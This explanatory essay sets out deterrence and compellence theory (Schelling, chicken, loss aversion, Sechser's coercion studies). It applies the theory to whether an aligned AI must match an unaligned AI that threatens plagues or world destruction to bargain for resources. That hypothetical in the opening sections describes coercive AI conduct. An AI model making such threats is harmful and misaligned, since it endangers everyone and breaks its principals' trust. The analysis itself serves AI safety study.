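# Deterrence, compellence and whether a defender of the status quo must match reckless threats

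## Why might a careful AI have to match a reckless opponent?

Deterrence means threatening an opponent to keep it from doing something it has not yet done. Compellence means threatening an opponent to make it do something, such as withdraw, pay or stop. The economist Thomas Schelling proposed the word "compellence" in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, because English had no good word for the idea. He argued that compellence is usually harder to achieve than deterrence. He was writing about states, mostly those with nuclear weapons.

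The same distinction bears on a newer problem in AI safety. An aligned AI tries to do what the people it works for want. An unaligned AI pursues some other goal and helps those people only when that serves its goal. Suppose the two bargain over the future, and the unaligned AI cares much less about avoiding a catastrophe that would ruin both sides. It seems the aligned AI must either run the same risks or give way.

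### The strategy-stealing assumption

Even without threats, aligned AI appears to compete at a disadvantage. People do not yet know what they want in the long run, so an AI that works for them cannot simply build towards a fixed end, as an AI with one simple goal can. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked how large this disadvantage is. In his starting case, humans control 99% of the world's resources and unaligned AI controls 1%. Another researcher, Jessica Taylor, had argued that humans should then expect to end up with 99% of the influence over the future. She imagined dividing them into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI and each as good at gaining influence. By symmetry, every group should end up with as much influence as the AI.

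The argument depends heavily on the premise "as good at gaining influence", which Christiano named the strategy-stealing assumption. It holds that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that would gain them a similar amount of flexible influence. Influence is flexible if its owners can decide later what to use it for. The name comes from game theory. As Christiano explained to a reader, the aligned AI only has to search for good plans by a method that works equally well, and does not have to watch its rival and copy it.

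An aligned AI can easily copy an unaligned AI's plan for making money by running the same line of business and paying the proceeds into a different bank account. Plans for forming alliances are harder to copy. If an agent prefers to work with others who share its values, its plan works only if those values are common, so only a majority can copy it successfully.

Christiano did not think the assumption was strictly true. He listed eleven ways it could fail, the most important being a failure to align AI in the first place, but still concluded that it was a good enough approximation to act on. In a poll attached to the essay, 18 of the 23 readers who responded gave that conclusion a probability below 50%.

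One of those readers, Lukas Finnveden, sorted the eleven failures and pointed out that Taylor's argument depends on the game being zero-sum, meaning that one party's loss is always another's gain. A threat to destroy things breaks that condition, because carrying it out leaves less for everyone.

### Three failures that involve threats

People are easy to kill, a problem Christiano called human fragility. An AI that serves them will want to keep them alive, both because they want to live and because it may need them to tell it what they want. An AI that cares only about making paperclips (a stock example of a pointless goal) could gain an edge over it by threatening to release an engineered plague or wreck the ecosystems that people depend on. Christiano noted that humans might have the edge instead, since an AI's values reside in machines that need a lot of complex infrastructure. As a last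 resort, an aligned AI could put people into storage and revive them later. Christiano thought this could work, though most people would be very unhappy in a world that required it. He thought it would almost certainly never be needed.

Christiano called another failure value-sensitive bargaining. Powerful agents who settle the future together will probably not just divide it and go their separate ways. They may trade, they may care what the others do with their shares, and they may be able to fight in ways that destroy much of what they are fighting over. In his example, 99% of agents hold values X and 1% hold values Y. The Y-agents threaten to destroy the world unless there is an even split, and he wrote that the X-agents have no way to copy this strategy. He did not explain why, but the X-agents could gain at most the last 1% by making the same threat, and they would be risking nearly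 everything to get it. Christiano had no strong view on how serious this failure was, but he could imagine it being "a big deal".

Christiano's list has a separate entry for recklessness. Some agents may not care whether the world survives, so they can use productive but risky strategies that a more cautious agent would refuse. He mostly had dangerous technologies in mind, but he also mentioned commitments that help in bargaining at the risk of losing part of the universe. Overall, he didn't think recklessness was a big problem, because he thought it was much easier to cause human extinction on purpose than by accident. He granted that fewer people are trying to kill everyone, but he didn't think the difference was large enough to outweigh this. He added that this depended on present technology and could change, and that he might be wrong even about the technology of the time. Wei Dai, another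 reader, objected that some people do want everyone dead, for instance to end suffering, and could build AIs with that aim. Christiano agreed that such people have an advantage and that it might deserve a separate entry.

His reassurance does not cover every form of the failure. It compares deliberate extinction with accidents, but a reckless bargainer may cause neither and still gain from the risk, if the other side will make concessions to remove the danger. In bargaining, then, a reckless opponent is one that accepts a higher chance of catastrophe than the other side would, because it places less value on what the catastrophe would destroy or has less to lose.

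### What makes a threat work

Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2019), in *We haven't got but one more day*, a study of the Cuban missile crisis, describe a threat as a response rule: if you do this, or fail to do that, I will do something that harms us both. Nobody has to carry out a threat that works, so there is no obvious limit to how large a threat should be. The Y-agents' threat is close to the largest possible.

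Large threats are hard to believe, though, because carrying them out would hurt the party that made them. A threat is credible to the extent that its target expects it to be carried out. Schelling remarked that nobody seemed to doubt that federal troops would defend California, but he had heard Frenchmen doubt that American troops would defend France. A threat to fight for one's own home usually needs no explaining, but a threat to fight for someone else's has to be made persuasive by more than words.

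Commitment is a step that makes it hard or impossible for a party to back out of its threat. Schelling's standard example is an army that burns the bridge behind it. An attacker who sees the bridge burn can no longer count on the defenders to retreat, even if they would prefer to. His modern example was Chiang Kai-shek, the Chinese Nationalist leader, who moved a large part of his best troops to the island of Quemoy. Evacuating them under fire would have been extremely difficult, so if attacked, the troops had to fight, and the United States probably had to help them.

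A reputation for being slightly mad can make a threat as credible as burning the bridge behind you. Schelling borrowed an example from *The Secret Agent*, Joseph Conrad's novel about anarchists in London. The chemist who makes their explosives carries nitroglycerin in his jacket and keeps one hand on the trigger. The police leave him alone because they believe he would blow himself up along with them. A threat can also work when the party making it would suffer more than the other side, as when pedestrians make trucks stop by walking out in front of them on busy streets.

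Schelling thought the American government had to rely on "brains and skill" rather than the chemist's method. Becoming fanatical would be a great sacrifice to make for convincing threats, he thought, and a government that must appear responsible cannot seem impetuous for ever. An aligned AI is in much the same position, since the people it works for would have little reason to trust a system that was ready to destroy them to win a negotiation.

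A huge threat may also fail or be carried out by mistake. Dixit and colleagues therefore argue that a strategist should use the smallest threat that will work. If only an enormous one is available, the strategist can scale it down by arranging in advance that defiance will bring disaster with some probability, controlling that probability but not the outcome. This is brinkmanship, the deliberate creation of a shared risk of disaster so that the other side gives way first. Instead of swearing to end the world, the Y-agents could start something with a one in twenty chance of ending it and offer to stop.

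A party that wants to deter can threaten punishment, which means hurting the challenger afterwards by more than it stood to gain, or rely on denial, which means being able to stop the challenger from succeeding. *Beyond deterrence* (2023) traces both terms to a 1961 work by the American political scientist Glenn Snyder. Zilincik (2026), in *Legacies Worth Considering*, an article for the US Army War College, reports that theorists of coercion generally prefer denial because they think it has more power to coerce, and because the means of denial are still useful for winning the war if deterrence fails. A reckless opponent is a further reason to prefer denial, because punishment works only on someone who minds the loss. For example, the London police could hardly have deterred Conrad's chemist by threatening to kill him.

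### The game of chicken

Game theorists' simplest model of brinkmanship is the game of chicken. Two drivers head straight for each other, and each can swerve or keep going. If only one swerves, that driver loses a little and the other wins a little. If neither swerves, they crash. The usual version gives both drivers the same payoffs, but in the table below the careful driver loses 1,000 in a crash and the reckless driver loses only 10. The careful driver's payoff comes first in each cell.

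| | Reckless driver swerves | Reckless driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Careful driver swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| **Careful driver goes straight** | +1, −1 | −1,000, −10 |

Let *p* be the careful driver's estimate of the chance that the other driver will go straight. Her average payoff is −*p* if she swerves and (1 − *p*) − 1,000*p* if she goes straight, so going straight is better only when *p* is below 1 in 1,000. The reckless driver loses 10 in a crash instead of 1,000, so he goes straight unless he thinks the chance that she will do the same is above 1 in 10. He will therefore accept a chance of a crash up to 100 times as high as she will.

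The reckless driver does not have to win. Each driver does better to swerve if the other is certain to go straight, so the game has two stable outcomes, one in which the careful driver swerves and one in which the reckless driver does. If the careful driver threw her steering wheel out of the window where he could see it, he would swerve, since losing 1 is better than losing 10. The winner is the driver the other believes is willing to crash, whether or not the belief is true. The careful driver therefore seems to need some recklessness of her own, or a convincing imitation of it. The game is so dangerous because both drivers can throw away their steering wheels at the same moment.

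This trick doesn't work on some opponents. If the reckless driver's loss from a crash is one half instead of 10, he does better by going straight whatever she does. The game is then, strictly speaking, no longer chicken, and nothing she does with her steering wheel will change his choice.

### Refusing and stopping

In Christiano's example, the X-agents already hold 99% of the world, while the Y-agents hold 1% and demand 50%. The X-agents are the defender, the party that wants to keep the status quo, meaning the existing distribution of whatever is in dispute. The Y-agents are the challenger. In Schelling's terms, the X-agents need only deter, while the Y-agents are trying to compel, because their threat gains them nothing unless the X-agents give in. A game of chicken lacks this asymmetry, since both drivers want the same stretch of road and neither has it yet. Reading the example as chicken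 leaves the X-agents to choose between building an AI that is willing to destroy the world and handing over nearly half of it.

A defender in this position may not have to match the challenger's threat. It could refuse, leaving the Y-agents to choose between destroying the world, themselves included, and carrying on with their 1%. Or it could prevent them from carrying out the threat, which is a kind of denial. Christiano leaned towards prevention. He wrote at the end of his essay that, in practice, a large coalition of humans is not limited to stealing strategies, since "a majority can simply stop a minority from doing something bad".

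He did not say how, and he assumed there would be a majority to do the stopping. Rohin Shah, who summarised the essay in a comment, expected that humans with 99% of the resources, aligned AI and no infighting would keep at least that share. Shah was less sure how the world would reach that position, because in the scenarios that worried him most, people deploy unaligned AI systems, which end up with most of the resources. Even a secure majority would have to find the threat and disarm it in time. If it instead refused to give in, it would be betting that the Y-agents prefer 1% of a surviving world to nothing, which may not be true of a sufficiently reckless opponent.

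## How does deterrence differ from compellence?

Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, explained the difference between deterring and compelling with two cars, one of them standing still, whereas in a game of chicken both are moving. He returned to the example in *Arms and Influence* and discussed the differences at greater length. He treated both deterrent and compellent threats as forms of coercion. Biddle, in *Coercion Theory*, an introduction for military officers and officials, contrasts coercion with what Schelling called brute force. A bulldozer can force its way through regardless of what anyone decides, but a coercer needs the target to choose to cooperate, however unwillingly.

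### The parked car

One driver has parked her car across a road, and a second driver wants to get past. If he keeps going, they will crash without her doing anything more. Her threat is passive, and he decides whether they collide.

Suppose a driver threatens to ram a stationary car unless the woman in it moves out of his way. While he can still brake, she can wait for him to do so. For his threat to work, he must be going too fast to stop, so that only she can prevent the crash, and she must still have time to move. Say she needs ten seconds to start the engine and pull clear, and he passes the last point at which braking would help three seconds before impact. She has no need to move until he passes that point, and by then it is too late. Schelling noted that if a car takes longer to start than to stop, the moving driver may be unable to arrange such a threat.

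Before an accident, there is often a period when only one party can still prevent it. Under the "last clear chance" doctrine in accident law, that party is responsible. Schelling argued that in strategy, when both sides dread a collision, the advantage often goes to the one that arranges the status quo in its favour and leaves the other with the last clear chance to stop. The parked driver does this by staying where she is, while the moving driver still needs to give her the last clear chance.

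Schelling found the same principle in Xenophon, the Greek soldier and historian. When an enemy threatened to attack, Xenophon placed his men with their backs to an impassable ravine, so that only the enemy could avoid a battle by withdrawing. When he had to charge a hill, he left its defenders a way to escape, which gave them the last chance to avoid the fight.

### Who has to act first

A party that wants to deter an opponent digs in, lays mines or takes on an obligation, then waits. Nothing more happens unless the opponent acts. A party that wants to compel usually has to start something that will stop only when the opponent responds, or irrevocably commit itself to starting it. An army can deter an advance by burning the bridge it would retreat across. To drive an enemy back by the same method, Schelling wrote, the army would have to set fire to the grass behind its own position with the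 wind blowing towards the enemy.

Schelling's main example of stage-setting was West Berlin, a Western-held enclave inside East Germany. Its garrison of about 12,000 Allied troops, 7,000 of them American, could not have stopped the Soviet army. But, as Schelling bluntly said, they could die in a way that guaranteed the fighting would not end there. Such a force is called a tripwire, because an attack on it sets off a much larger response. Schelling also mentioned the journalist Walter Lippmann's comparison with the plate glass window of a jewellery shop, which anyone can break, but not without causing an uproar.

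Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, apparently saw that geography could give his side the same advantage. He liked to say that Berlin was not worth a war. When someone reminded him that it was not worth a war to him either, he reportedly replied that it was the Western powers who would have to cross a frontier.

Punishment meant to compel tends to go on *until* the target acts, because starting an action is often the only way to become committed to it. Punishment meant to deter begins only *if* the target acts.

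### Deadlines

A deterrent threat needs no deadline. Mines, for example, explode whenever someone crosses the minefield, and the people who laid them hope no one ever does. A compellent threat, such as one meant to make someone leave, needs a deadline because a target that can always comply tomorrow has no reason to comply today. The deadline is hard to choose because it must give the target enough time to comply without being so late that the target doesn't need to.

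The pressure also has to last as long as compliance takes. When Schelling was writing, the United States was bombing North Vietnam to make it reduce its support for the Vietcong, the communist insurgents in the South. He pointed out that the United States could not usefully run a six-week bombing campaign and stop it once the insurgents had been quiet for six months.

A coercer who wants lasting good behaviour therefore needs some hold over the target after the pressure ends. Schelling cited an account by Lord Portal, a British air force commander, of the bombing of rebellious Arab villages. Besides a fine, the British demanded hostages, apparently in part so that they could enforce the terms without bombing again.

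### How clear the demand is

"Stop where you are" is a simple instruction, but "go back" leaves open how far. In 1956 Soviet troops put down an uprising in Hungary. Schelling imagined a Western force setting out to relieve Budapest, hoping the Soviets would give way rather than fight. The force would first have needed to decide what counted as Budapest. If the Soviets had begun to yield, its aim might have grown to include all of Hungary, and they could not have known where it would stop after that. The Berlin garrison avoided this problem because its position showed what it was defending.

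Demanding a result is even harder than demanding an action. If a government demands that a country receiving its aid end corruption, that country may try and fail, or improve by luck without trying. Either way, the two governments can argue about whether it complied.

A compellent action can make its aim clearer if it is connected to the demand. If the Soviet Union had wanted an American airline to stop flying to Berlin, it could have harassed the airline's planes on the Berlin route or over the Pacific. Schelling thought harassment over the Pacific would have been less persuasive, because the airline would have had less reason to believe the harassment would stop when the Berlin flights did. Deterrent threats often have this connection already.

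The line a defender protects is not always clear, and a defender who leaves it vague loses one of the main advantages of deterrence. The West had a precise commitment to West Berlin but only a vague one to the city as a whole. When the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, Western governments were able to decide that they had no obligation to knock it down. Schelling thought the Soviets had probably expected this.

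### Whether the target can believe the assurance

Deterrence and compellence both need a credible threat and a credible assurance of restraint, according to *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021). The assurance is the stated or implied promise that the target will be left alone if it complies. For example, "One more step and I shoot" works as a threat only if the target also believes "and if you stop, I won't".

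In deterrence, each day that the target stays back and nobody shoots is more evidence that the deterrer will keep its promise not to shoot. A coercer who says "move back a mile or I shoot" has to promise not to demand a second mile, and the target cannot check that promise before it moves. The Y-agents in Christiano's example have the same problem, because once they had half the world, they could make the same threat to get the rest.

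Sometimes nobody can make the necessary promise, even if both sides would benefit from it. Schelling's example was a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner but fears that the prisoner will identify him. The prisoner would gladly promise to keep quiet but has no way to commit himself to keeping the promise. Schelling suggested that the prisoner might commit a crime in front of the kidnapper, so that each could incriminate the other.

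In *The Art of Coercion*, Pauly (2025) argues that scholars and governments have paid too much attention to threats and too little to assurances. Pauly counted on average thirteen times as many threats as assurances in the US National Security Strategy documents published since 1987. Steps that make a threat more believable can also make the assurance less believable, a problem Pauly calls the assurance dilemma. A stronger coercer can more credibly threaten harm, but less stops it from doing that harm after the target complies. A government can make sanctions more painful by recruiting allies to impose them, but it may then be unable to persuade all the allies to lift them.

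A target that expects punishment whether or not it gives way has no reason to give way. Pauly reports that Saddam Hussein, facing demands in the 1990s to give up Iraq's weapons programmes, told his advisers that they could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". Schelling described the same effect at home, where he sometimes used the vague threat of his anger to make his children behave. The threat stopped working as soon as one of them pointed out that "Daddy's mad already".

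Pauly tested the argument on attempts to stop South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran from getting nuclear weapons. All four were attempts at compellence, which Pauly chose because credible assurances are harder to give in compellence than in deterrence. The cases are evidence that assurances matter, but since none involved deterrence, they cannot show how much easier assurances are to give there. Deterrence can also fail for lack of an assurance. Schelling warned that an enemy who expects to be attacked whatever it does has more reason to strike first.

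Compliance with a compellent threat is also easier to see, which can make it humiliating. China never had to admit that American threats had kept it from invading Taiwan, but a government that withdraws its troops after an ultimatum can hardly say that it was about to do so anyway.

### How large a threat can be

A threat that works never has to be carried out, so a tripwire can be set to blow up far more than it protects. In a 1960 footnote, Schelling compared threatening atomic destruction for small offences to threatening a long prison sentence for overstaying at a parking meter. Either threat would be excessive for its purpose, but the excess would do no harm as long as people believed the threat and obeyed.

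The same reasoning fails for compellence, because the party making the threat usually has to start carrying it out and bear the consequences until the target gives way. Schelling imagined someone threatening to throw a large bomb unless somebody moves. Nobody will believe the threat until the bomb has been thrown, when it is too late to prevent the damage. In the film of *A High Wind in Jamaica*, a pirate captain puts a knife to a prisoner's throat to make him say where some money is hidden. The mate laughs, because everyone present knows that a dead man cannot tell them. The Y-agents' threat has the same defect, since destroying the world would destroy the half they want.

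A coercer in this position can turn to brinkmanship. Schelling gave the example of a man in a boat who wants his companion to row. She will not believe him if he threatens to tip the boat over and drown them both. But if he starts rocking the boat, he may not be able to keep it from capsizing, so she has a reason to row.

He invented a purer case, a box containing a roulette wheel. The wheel spins once a day, and a total war starts if it lands on a certain number. The owner switches the box on, proves to the other side that he cannot switch it off, and explains that it will stop when they meet his demands. The owner does not have to threaten to start a war himself, because the box can start one without any further action from him.

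The owner cannot set the odds as high as he likes, because he faces them too from the moment the box starts, even if the other side begins to comply at once. If the risk of disaster is *r* each week and compliance takes *n* weeks, the total risk is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The 1% a week that Schelling mentioned comes to about 10% over ten weeks and 41% over a year. If the opponent needs ten weeks to comply and the owner will accept a 5% chance of disaster, the weekly risk can be only about 0.5%. A larger threat would frighten the opponent more but would be too dangerous to start. A deterrent tripwire adds no such risk while everyone stays on their own side of it, provided it does not go off by accident.

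The box comes close to Schelling's ideal compellent action, which does little harm if the target complies quickly and great harm if it does not. The party that started the action cannot stop it, but it stops automatically when the target complies. Schelling found it hard to name important international events with all these features. In practice, the coercer can often call off the pressure, which gives the target a reason to hold out. If compliance does not end the pressure automatically, the target has to worry about what else the coercer will demand before ending it.

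### Where the distinction blurs

Threats to make an opponent stop something already under way are hard to classify as deterrence or compellence. In 1960 Schelling grouped them with threats to make an opponent act. In 1966 he said more cautiously that they have some of the character of compellence. The political scientist Alexander Downes, whose definition Biddle quotes, counts them as compellence. They share its problems of timing, since the opponent has to change what it is doing and needs to know by when. But it may be clear how much to demand. A government that objects to spy flights over its territory can demand that there be none. A demand to stop supporting insurgents is less clear, because the support can take many forms and is difficult to observe.

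Deterrence can also require action. If an opponent crosses the line because it did not believe the threat, the defender may resist in the hope that losses will persuade the opponent to stop. This can work only if the forbidden act takes time, as an invasion usually does. Even resistance that fails may discourage the next attack. Schelling mentioned the fifteenth-century Swiss, who owed part of their reputation to the way they lost battles.

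An article from the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, rejects this use of the word. It argues that deterrence has by definition failed if a state has to use force because its target refused to comply, and that officials who speak of "reestablishing deterrence" are confusing it with coercion (by which the article means compellence). For an invasion still in progress, the disagreement is mostly about words. It matters more once the opponent has what it wanted. Schelling wrote that by the time President Kennedy decided to resist the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, he was no longer in a position to deter and had to compel, which was harder. The missiles could stay where they were unless Kennedy acted. A defender can therefore lose the advantages of deterrence even if its aims haven't changed.

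Once fighting starts, the difference between deterrence and compellence may disappear. Taking territory, holding it and recovering it can all require much the same strategy, whoever had it first. In the Korean War, American forces were often on the defensive in the North and on the offensive in the South. Schelling thought the original owner might keep one advantage, because the old boundary makes clear what the owner is asking for.

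### A test for everyday threats

A quick way to classify a threat is to ask whether the party making it would be content with things as they are. If so, it is trying to deter, and if not, it is trying to compel. By this test, the parked driver is trying to deter the driver who is trying to compel her to move.

Biddle gives the example of a householder who puts up a sign advertising a burglar alarm. The sign is a deterrent because she would be happy if nothing ever happened. It needs no deadline, and a burglar who walks past has no reason to fear that the alarm will go off anyway.

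Workers who threaten to strike for higher pay are trying to compel, because they want to change the present wage. They have to name a figure and a date, and if the employer refuses, they have to go without wages for as long as the strike lasts. They may also have to convince the employer that they will not demand more next month.

Library fines for overdue books are compellent. A borrower may keep a book until it is due, but then owes a fine that grows each day until they return it. The fine starts small and stops growing when the borrower complies, much as Schelling's ideal requires. But a borrower who already owes a lot may prefer to stay away. Schelling observed that when libraries campaign for the return of overdue books, they have to offer forgiveness as well.

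## Why might a holder resist harder than a challenger presses?

Schelling's explanations mostly concern the mechanics of threats, such as who has to act first and what makes the pressure stop. A challenger could solve all these problems and still fail, because the holder, who already has the thing in dispute, may be willing to suffer more to keep it than the challenger will to get it. Political scientists, psychologists and biologists have proposed several reasons why this might be so. Most of these reasons would apply to any agent with something to lose, but loss aversion is a claim about people.

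### The balance of stakes

The simplest reason is that holders usually value what is in dispute more than challengers do. The political scientist Robert Jervis made this argument about nuclear crises, notably in his 1989 book *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution*. When each side can destroy the other, resolve matters more than the size of an arsenal in determining who gives way. Jervis thought the side defending the status quo usually had more resolve because it had more at stake. Levy, reviewing the work of the political scientist Alexander George, notes that George also stressed asymmetry of motivation, meaning that one side cares more about the outcome than the other.

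Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing defined resolve in 1977 as the greatest risk of a breakdown in bargaining that a party will accept to stand firm. Suppose a holder would lose 20 by yielding and 1,000 in a war. The holder does better to stand firm as long as the chance of war is below 2%. A challenger that would gain 10 if the holder yielded, and would also lose 1,000 in a war, will accept at most about a 1% chance of war. If both sides know this, the challenger should back down first.

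Holders tend to have more at stake because their plans depend on what they already have. In a dispute over land, for example, the holder's people have settled there, while the challenger is already managing without it. This reasoning applies to anyone whose plans rely on their present resources, and it doesn't depend on human psychology.

In *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, Sechser argues that American threats against Libya failed in 2011 because the United States, as the challenger, had too little at stake. He says it was never willing to accept the casualties of a ground war and occupation, and that the Libyan leader, Muammar Qaddafi, knew this. President Obama had publicly ruled out sending ground troops. Qaddafi was fighting to stay in power and, as it turned out, to stay alive.

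However, threats can still work against a determined holder, because the challenger can ask for less. Sechser, in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, models a challenger that demands a share of something the target owns. If the target refuses, they fight a war that damages both sides, and the winner takes everything. Suppose the challenger would win 60% of the time, the target would suffer damage equal to 10, and the whole thing is worth 100 to the target. Refusing is then worth 40 − 10 = 30 on average, so the target will give up as much as 70% to avoid a war. If the whole thing is instead worth 500, refusing is worth 200 − 10 = 190, or 38% of the total, so the target will give up at most 62%.

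A challenger that knows this will ask for 62% instead of 70% and get it. The holder keeps more because it cares more, but the threat still succeeds. Sechser's model implies that when challengers are unsure how determined a target is, their threats are more likely to succeed against targets they believe to be highly resolved, because they demand less of them. A count of failed threats is therefore a poor measure of how much more holders care. The argument assumes that the thing in dispute can be divided, which is not true when, say, a challenger demands that a ruler leave office.

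The challenger can also have more at stake than the defender. A defender may be protecting someone else's home, like the American troops whom Schelling's Frenchmen doubted, or holding a remote outpost that it hardly uses. Neighbours who demand a province are also likely to want it badly, because those who want it only a little rarely risk a war by demanding it.

A holder can care more about the prize than the challenger does and still be the first to give way. If the challenger in the first example would lose only 90 in a war instead of 1,000, it will accept a 10% chance of war for the same gain of 10. The holder will accept only a fifth of that risk because, although it values the prize twice as much, it would lose eleven times as much in a war.

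### Loss aversion

Even if both sides would get the same use out of the thing, the holder might fight harder if losing something hurts more than gaining it pleases. Psychologists call this loss aversion. It is part of prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced in 1979. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, often what they have now, and give losses more weight than gains of the same size.

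Some of the best-known evidence comes from experiments with coffee mugs. In *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990) randomly divided 77 Canadian students into sellers, buyers and choosers. Each seller received a mug and said at which prices they would sell it. Buyers said at which prices they would buy a mug with their own money. Choosers received no mug, but at each price they chose between a mug and that amount in cash. The median valuation was $7.12 among sellers, $3.12 among choosers and $2.87 among buyers.

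The choosers are the most informative group because they had the same options as the sellers, a mug or some money. The only difference was that the sellers had already been told the mug was theirs. Kahneman and his colleagues concluded that people were reluctant to give up what they had, rather than reluctant to spend. The extra value people place on something because they own it is called the endowment effect.

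The sellers might have been asking for too much out of a habit of haggling. To rule this out, the researchers ran another experiment in which they drew the price at random, so nobody could influence it. Sellers still wanted a median of $5.75, while buyers offered $2.25. If ownership made no difference, about half the mugs, or 14 to 15, should have changed hands, but only six did.

The researchers also ran markets in tokens that students could exchange for a set amount of cash. Across four experiments, students made 91% of the expected trades in tokens but only 31% in mugs, pens and other goods, so they evidently understood how to trade. The researchers expected no endowment effect for tokens, or for anything else that people hold only to exchange. By the same reasoning, a government might part fairly easily with territory it had seized as a bargaining chip.

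Sechser (2011), in *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*, credits the political scientists James Davis and Gary Schaub with using loss aversion to explain why compellence might be harder than deterrence. Davis did so in his 2000 book *Threats and Promises*. A target that complies with a deterrent threat goes without a gain, while one that complies with a compellent threat accepts a loss. A loss-averse target should therefore resist compellence more strongly, even if the same island is at stake.

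Schaub (2004), in *Deterrence, Compellence, and Prospect Theory*, pointed out that expected utility theory, in which people weight the value of each outcome by its probability, does not predict that a holder will resist harder than a challenger presses. If an island is worth 10, a coercer must threaten an expected punishment of more than 10 either to deter someone from taking it or to make someone who already has it hand it over.

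Now suppose that losses count twice as much as gains. A punishment of *P* is a loss in either case, so it feels like 2*P*. Someone deciding whether to take the island compares 2*P* with a gain of 10, so any punishment above 5 is enough to deter them. Someone deciding whether to give it up compares 2*P* with a loss that feels like 20, so the punishment must be above 10 to compel them. Compellence then requires a threat twice as large as deterrence does.

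Schaub acknowledged that expected utility theory could also produce a difference, but only if outside circumstances consistently made compellence harder. The timing problems Schelling described might be such circumstances. Prospect theory does not require such circumstances, because the difference follows from how people value outcomes. It also predicts that people will often gamble to avoid a certain loss, which gives a target another reason to risk war instead of handing over the island.

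Experiments on students with mugs may not apply to governments facing war. Cebul and colleagues cite research suggesting that policymaking elites are less inclined than ordinary citizens to take risks to avoid losses. *Loss Aversion and Foreign Policy Resolve* (2013) offers some evidence from policymakers themselves. It covers 100 trade disputes that the United States started under Section 301, a law that lets it retaliate against other countries' trade practices. American policymakers showed more resolve when trying to avoid losses than when seeking new gains. But the United States was making the demands in these disputes, so loss aversion seems to have made the challenger more stubborn.

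A challenger feels a loss whenever it thinks of what it demands as already its own. After Germany annexed Alsace and part of Lorraine in 1871, a French government that demanded them back would have been the challenger, but many French people thought of the provinces as taken from them. When both sides see themselves as avoiding a loss, loss aversion gives the holder no particular advantage and makes it harder for either to give way.

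Researchers have also questioned loss aversion itself. In 2005 the economists Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler gave people training, practice rounds and anonymity before asking them to value mugs, and found no significant gap between buyers' and sellers' valuations. David Gal and Derek Rucker argued in 2018 that the evidence did not support a general tendency for losses to outweigh gains. They suggested that people often keep what they have out of inertia. Inertia would be a much weaker reason to expect holders to resist threats, since a threat gives them a strong reason to act.

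In 2024, Alexander Brown and colleagues combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found that, on average, people gave losses about twice as much weight as gains. Loss aversion therefore seems real in many settings, though the mug experiments are weaker evidence for it than they once appeared. As an explanation for why holders resist, it depends entirely on psychology, because a decision maker that gave equal weight to gains and losses would have no such reason to fight harder for what it already had.

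### Fear of further demands

A holder may refuse a demand it could meet with little loss because it expects another to follow. Sechser attributes this kind of argument to the political scientist Barry Posen, who wrote that giving in to a compellent threat invites further predation but giving in to a deterrent threat does not. Canceling an invasion and handing over a province both show that threats can work on a state, but only handing over the province leaves it with less to resist the next demand.

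In *Goliath's Curse*, Sechser (2010) used this fear to explain why threats against much weaker states often fail. Suppose a strong challenger demands a strip of land worth 10 to the holder. If the holder refuses, it expects a war that will leave it 15 worse off, including the chance of losing the land anyway. If nothing else were at stake, it would hand over the land.

The challenger does not know how much the holder is willing to suffer, so it learns from the holder's response. If the holder gives in easily, the challenger has more reason to make further demands. Suppose the holder would lose 10 by giving in now and 15 by fighting. Suppose it also thinks that giving in would bring a 50% chance of further demands that would make it lose another 20, while fighting now would prevent them. Its expected loss from giving in is then 10 + (0.5 × 20) = 20, which is more than the 15 it would lose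 by fighting.

Promising not to ask again is unlikely to help a strong challenger, because of Pauly's assurance dilemma. But fear of further demands doesn't have to make a threat fail. In the example, the challenger could reduce its demand or offer the holder something worth 6 in return, so that the holder would lose less by giving in than by fighting. Sechser argued that challengers who recognised these fears could offer enough to satisfy even a holder that cared about its reputation. However, challengers often underestimate the fears, and Sechser argued that military strength makes this mistake more likely.

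A challenger could easily underestimate what the holder would lose by giving in. If it has no plans to return, it might put the chance of further demands at 10%. It would then think the holder would lose only 12 by giving in, and see no need to offer anything. In *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, Sechser adds that powerful challengers are tempted to make larger and riskier demands.

Sechser's main example is the 1939 crisis between the Soviet Union and Finland. Stalin wanted to protect Leningrad from a possible German attack, so he demanded a naval base on the Finnish peninsula of Hanko, a change to the border near the city and several islands in the Gulf of Finland. To find out how much the Finns would give up, Soviet negotiators at one stage kept pointing to a map and asking, "would you perhaps give up this island?" The Finns recognized the tactic and refused to cooperate. Stalin moderated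 some of his demands but rejected Finnish counteroffers, and he invaded on 30 November.

After more than three months of fighting that killed perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers, Finland sued for peace and gave up more territory than Stalin had originally demanded in autumn 1939. Judged by territory alone, Finland would have done better to accept his demands. But Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania agreed to Soviet bases that same autumn, and the Soviet Union annexed all three in 1940, while Finland stayed independent. This does not prove that fighting saved Finland, but it suggests that the Finns had good reason to worry about what would follow the first demand.

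Sechser (2018), in *Reputations and Signaling in Coercive Bargaining*, found the same pattern across more than 200 coercive threats. Challengers succeeded more often when something limited their ability to make further challenges. Targets were more likely to resist a challenger that was close by, had been aggressive towards them before or could project its power. Cebul and colleagues note that Sechser acknowledged the data could not prove that distrust of the challenger's assurances explained these results.

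In Sechser's account, the holder fights because it hopes to discourage later demands. Cebul and colleagues also propose a simpler explanation for refusals, which is that the holder expects more demands whatever it does, so it may as well keep what it has for as long as it can. If they are right, a holder might refuse even when nobody would ever learn how it had responded.

A survey of 1,028 Americans in March 2018 tested the role of assurances. Respondents read about an imaginary crisis in 2025 in which China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. The researchers randomly varied which country was militarily stronger in the region. They also varied whether China had kept an earlier territorial agreement with Vietnam or had pressed Vietnam for more.

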